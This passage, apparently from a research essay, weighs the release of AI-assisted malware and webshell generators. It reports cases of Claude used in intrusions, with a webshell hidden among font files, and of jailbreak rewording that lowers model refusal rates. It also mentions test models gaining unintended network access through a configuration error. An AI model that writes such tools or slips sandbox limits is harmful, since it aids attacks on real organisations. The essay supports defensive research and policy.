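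The same publication describes a French-speaking hacktivist who used Claude in spring 2026 against European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. After finding a flaw that allowed uploads to one site, the attacker built a webshell on the spot and hid it among font files. The attacker also contaminated the victim's backups, so restoring them would have brought the infection back. Anthropic implies that Claude helped write the webshell but doesn't state how much. A script written for one intrusion would be unlikely to match a signature based on known samples, but Anthropic doesn't report whether any scanner examined this webshell.

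Few counts of misuse exist. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common use was writing malware and other offensive tools, which 67.3% of the accounts (about 560) did, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The figure covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, so it does not measure how many criminals use AI, and it leaves out anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

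Laboratory tests show what models can do under chosen conditions, but they don't show what criminals are doing. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once, covering network attacks, software flaws and evasion. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), by December 2026 two OpenAI models had taken over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run of a UK AI Security Institute test. However, the models had their safeguards off, faced no human defenders and started with more access than intended.

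Laboratory work can closely resemble actual attacks. Russo's team had built a prototype nearly identical to LameHug before the malware became public. The webshell generators in the research literature are also laboratory demonstrations, and none of the attacks described above is known to have used one.

### Arguments for open release

Reproducibility is the best-supported reason to publish. Without public code, an attempt to replicate non-negative MalConv failed. Openness can also support further research. Joyce and colleagues count more than 600 citations of the original EMBER release, from over 350 institutions. In a sample of the citing papers, 36.2% concerned defensive uses of machine learning and 18.1% offensive ones. These percentages are only a rough guide to who benefits, because a language model helped sort the papers and many of the offensive ones probably aim to improve defences.

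However, EMBER achieved this without distributing malware. Its record supports releasing feature vectors and classifiers, but provides little evidence about whether working samples or generators need to be public.

Most teams test a hardened detector on samples from their own generator, as Ding did with ShellForge. A shared set of evasive webshell files, unlike shared vectors, would allow fairer comparisons, and researchers could check that each webshell works. An independent laboratory could hold the files without publishing them, run other teams' detectors on them and publish the results. Keeping the test set private would also stop people from training on it. But everyone would have to trust the laboratory's labels and pay for its upkeep.

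Supporters of openness can also argue that attackers already have what they need. Anyone could download the webshell that Mertens examined, and a Telegram channel promoted it as a tool for testing defences.

Attackers use what others publish. Anthropic found several groups using public frameworks for AI-driven attacks, including one called PentAGI. Google saw a suspected Chinese-linked group use two similar tools against a Japanese technology company. It also saw attackers experiment with a public add-on for AI models that distils more than 85,000 vulnerability reports, collected by a Chinese bug bounty programme between 2010 and 2016. Old security data can become useful to attackers again when someone puts it in a form that a model can use. A proposed release should be compared with what is already available, and a generator that evades current scanners would add much more than another copy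 of a familiar webshell.

### Arguments for restriction

The first concern is that a generator lets people without the necessary skill carry out attacks. The ransomware seller in Anthropic's 2025 case supports this, but that person used a general-purpose model, so withholding an academic generator would not have stopped the sale. General models have also improved so much that a small model trained in 2025 may offer little extra ability. Its main attraction now would be that it runs privately, so no company can refuse requests or ban the user.

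The ability to produce adversarial malware at scale is another reason for caution. Pierazzi and colleagues needed less than 100 seconds to alter most apps and never more than about 33 minutes, which led them to call "adversarial-malware as a service" a realistic threat. The time per working app must have been longer, given the failures that Scano and colleagues later found. But failures matter less to an attacker than to a researcher measuring survival rates, because an attacker can discard broken files automatically and needs only one that works.

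Attackers can also reuse a successful method before defenders react. In one of Anthropic's cases, a criminal group found a way to steal credentials from an AI company's testing system, then tried it on about thirty other AI companies in roughly four days. Researchers can reduce this risk by warning the affected vendor and giving it time to respond before publishing, or by working with it from the start, as Nasr and colleagues did. Warning vendors is harder for webshells, because many scanners may share a weakness and some administrators rarely update theirs.

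Overall, the evidence favours publishing findings, feature vectors and checked rewrites openly, and sharing new working samples and effective generators only with people whose identity and purpose have been verified. This is somewhat less convenient for researchers, but they can still replicate results.

### Model refusals

Commercial language models are supposed to refuse requests for malware. In *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how often models refuse, using MalwareBench, a set of 320 malicious coding requests. They gave 29 models each request in plain form and then in versions reworded with 11 jailbreak methods to get around the models' safeguards. On average, the models refused 60.93% of the plain requests.

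The paper reports a 39.92% refusal rate for disguised requests, but this is inconsistent with its other figures. It lists rates of 51.50% for coding models and 41.47% for general ones, and an average over both groups cannot be lower than both. The results for individual models average 49.65%. This average is also uncertain, because three language models judged the answers, and the average refusal rate ranged from 40.68% to 63.20% depending on the judge.

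A refusal rate also doesn't measure ability. Li and colleagues observed that small models sometimes seem safe only because they cannot do the task. A very weak model with a 50% refusal rate may be less useful to an attacker than a strong one that refuses 90% of the time.

Newer models refuse more often. In OpenAI's own tests with jailbreaks for cyber requests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests differ from MalwareBench, so the figures do not measure progress since 2025. The remaining 8.5% still matters because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success.

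Real attempts are not independent, and repeated attempts can attract attention. For users flagged as potentially high risk, OpenAI makes the model refuse a wider range of requests that have both harmful and legitimate uses. This should help against someone who splits a request for malware into innocent-looking steps. It may also block security researchers, whose requests can look the same.

### Vetted access for security researchers

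Vetted access gives approved people a model with fewer restrictions. According to infosecge's *The AI cyber race* (2026), OpenAI opened GPT-5.5-Cyber to more vetted security professionals in May. In December, the company said access to GPT-6.2 Astra's cybersecurity functions required separate verification, according to UNIAN's Ukrainian news article *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. For people who test webshell detectors, such access could remove a flaw in earlier comparisons, where refusals made it hard to tell what a model could do.

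Vetting works only while approved users keep control of their accounts. Anthropic describes groups that tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One group tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model without success. Ordinary access was easier to steal. The hacktivist who planted the webshell used other people's access keys to run the campaign for a month, so the activity appeared to come from legitimate customers. A research team with vetted access should protect its keys as carefully as its malware.

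Neither refusals nor vetting can control a model that people run themselves. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, the UK AI Security Institute thinks that as early as 2027, open-weight models may match the cyber abilities it measured in December 2026. If so, restrictions on commercial models will mainly give defenders time to improve their scanners and patch their servers.

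### Isolated laboratories

Researchers who handle working samples need to keep them away from real systems. Košťál and Jureček ran their generators in containers. Containers separate programs from one another but normally share the host's operating system kernel, so a virtual machine is safer for executing malware. A webshell laboratory also needs a web server that holds no real data and has no route to the internet.

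Isolation can fail through simple mistakes. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the UK institute as saying that it disabled internet access during its tests. A configuration error inside the simulated network still gave the models unintended access. A laboratory should therefore check whether a harmless program can connect to outside systems before it runs a malicious one. This check matters more when an AI agent generates and tests the samples, because the agent may look for ways around an obstacle.

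Samples can also reach outsiders through VirusTotal, which shares files it receives. A team that plans to restrict access to its samples should decide beforehand whether to scan them there.

### Conference rules and the law

Academic conferences encourage both openness and caution. USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, introduced rules for its 2025 edition that require authors to discuss the ethics of their work and to share their code and data or explain why they cannot. A risk of misuse can be a valid explanation, but reviewers then have to judge results that they may be unable to check. Giving reviewers controlled access to the withheld material would help them check those results.

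University ethics boards may not assess these risks, because many review only research on human subjects. Building a webshell generator involves no human subjects, although real samples can contain victims' addresses or passwords. The Menlo Report, a 2012 statement of ethical principles for computing research sponsored by the US Department of Homeland Security, recommends that researchers consider harm to anyone their work might affect, not only to research subjects.

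Criminal liability usually depends on a person's purpose. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, which dozens of countries have joined, requires members to criminalise making or distributing programs designed mainly for computer crime, if the person intends that use. It explicitly excludes authorised testing and protection of computer systems from this rule. US federal law focuses on acts such as intentionally damaging a computer by sending it harmful code.

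Britain's Computer Misuse Act can also apply to people who don't intend a crime. Under section 3A, it is an offence to supply a program believing that others are likely to use it for computer crime. A researcher who posts an effective webshell generator for anyone to download could struggle to deny having expected misuse. Checking who wants the generator, and why, makes that denial more credible and keeps the generator from some attackers.
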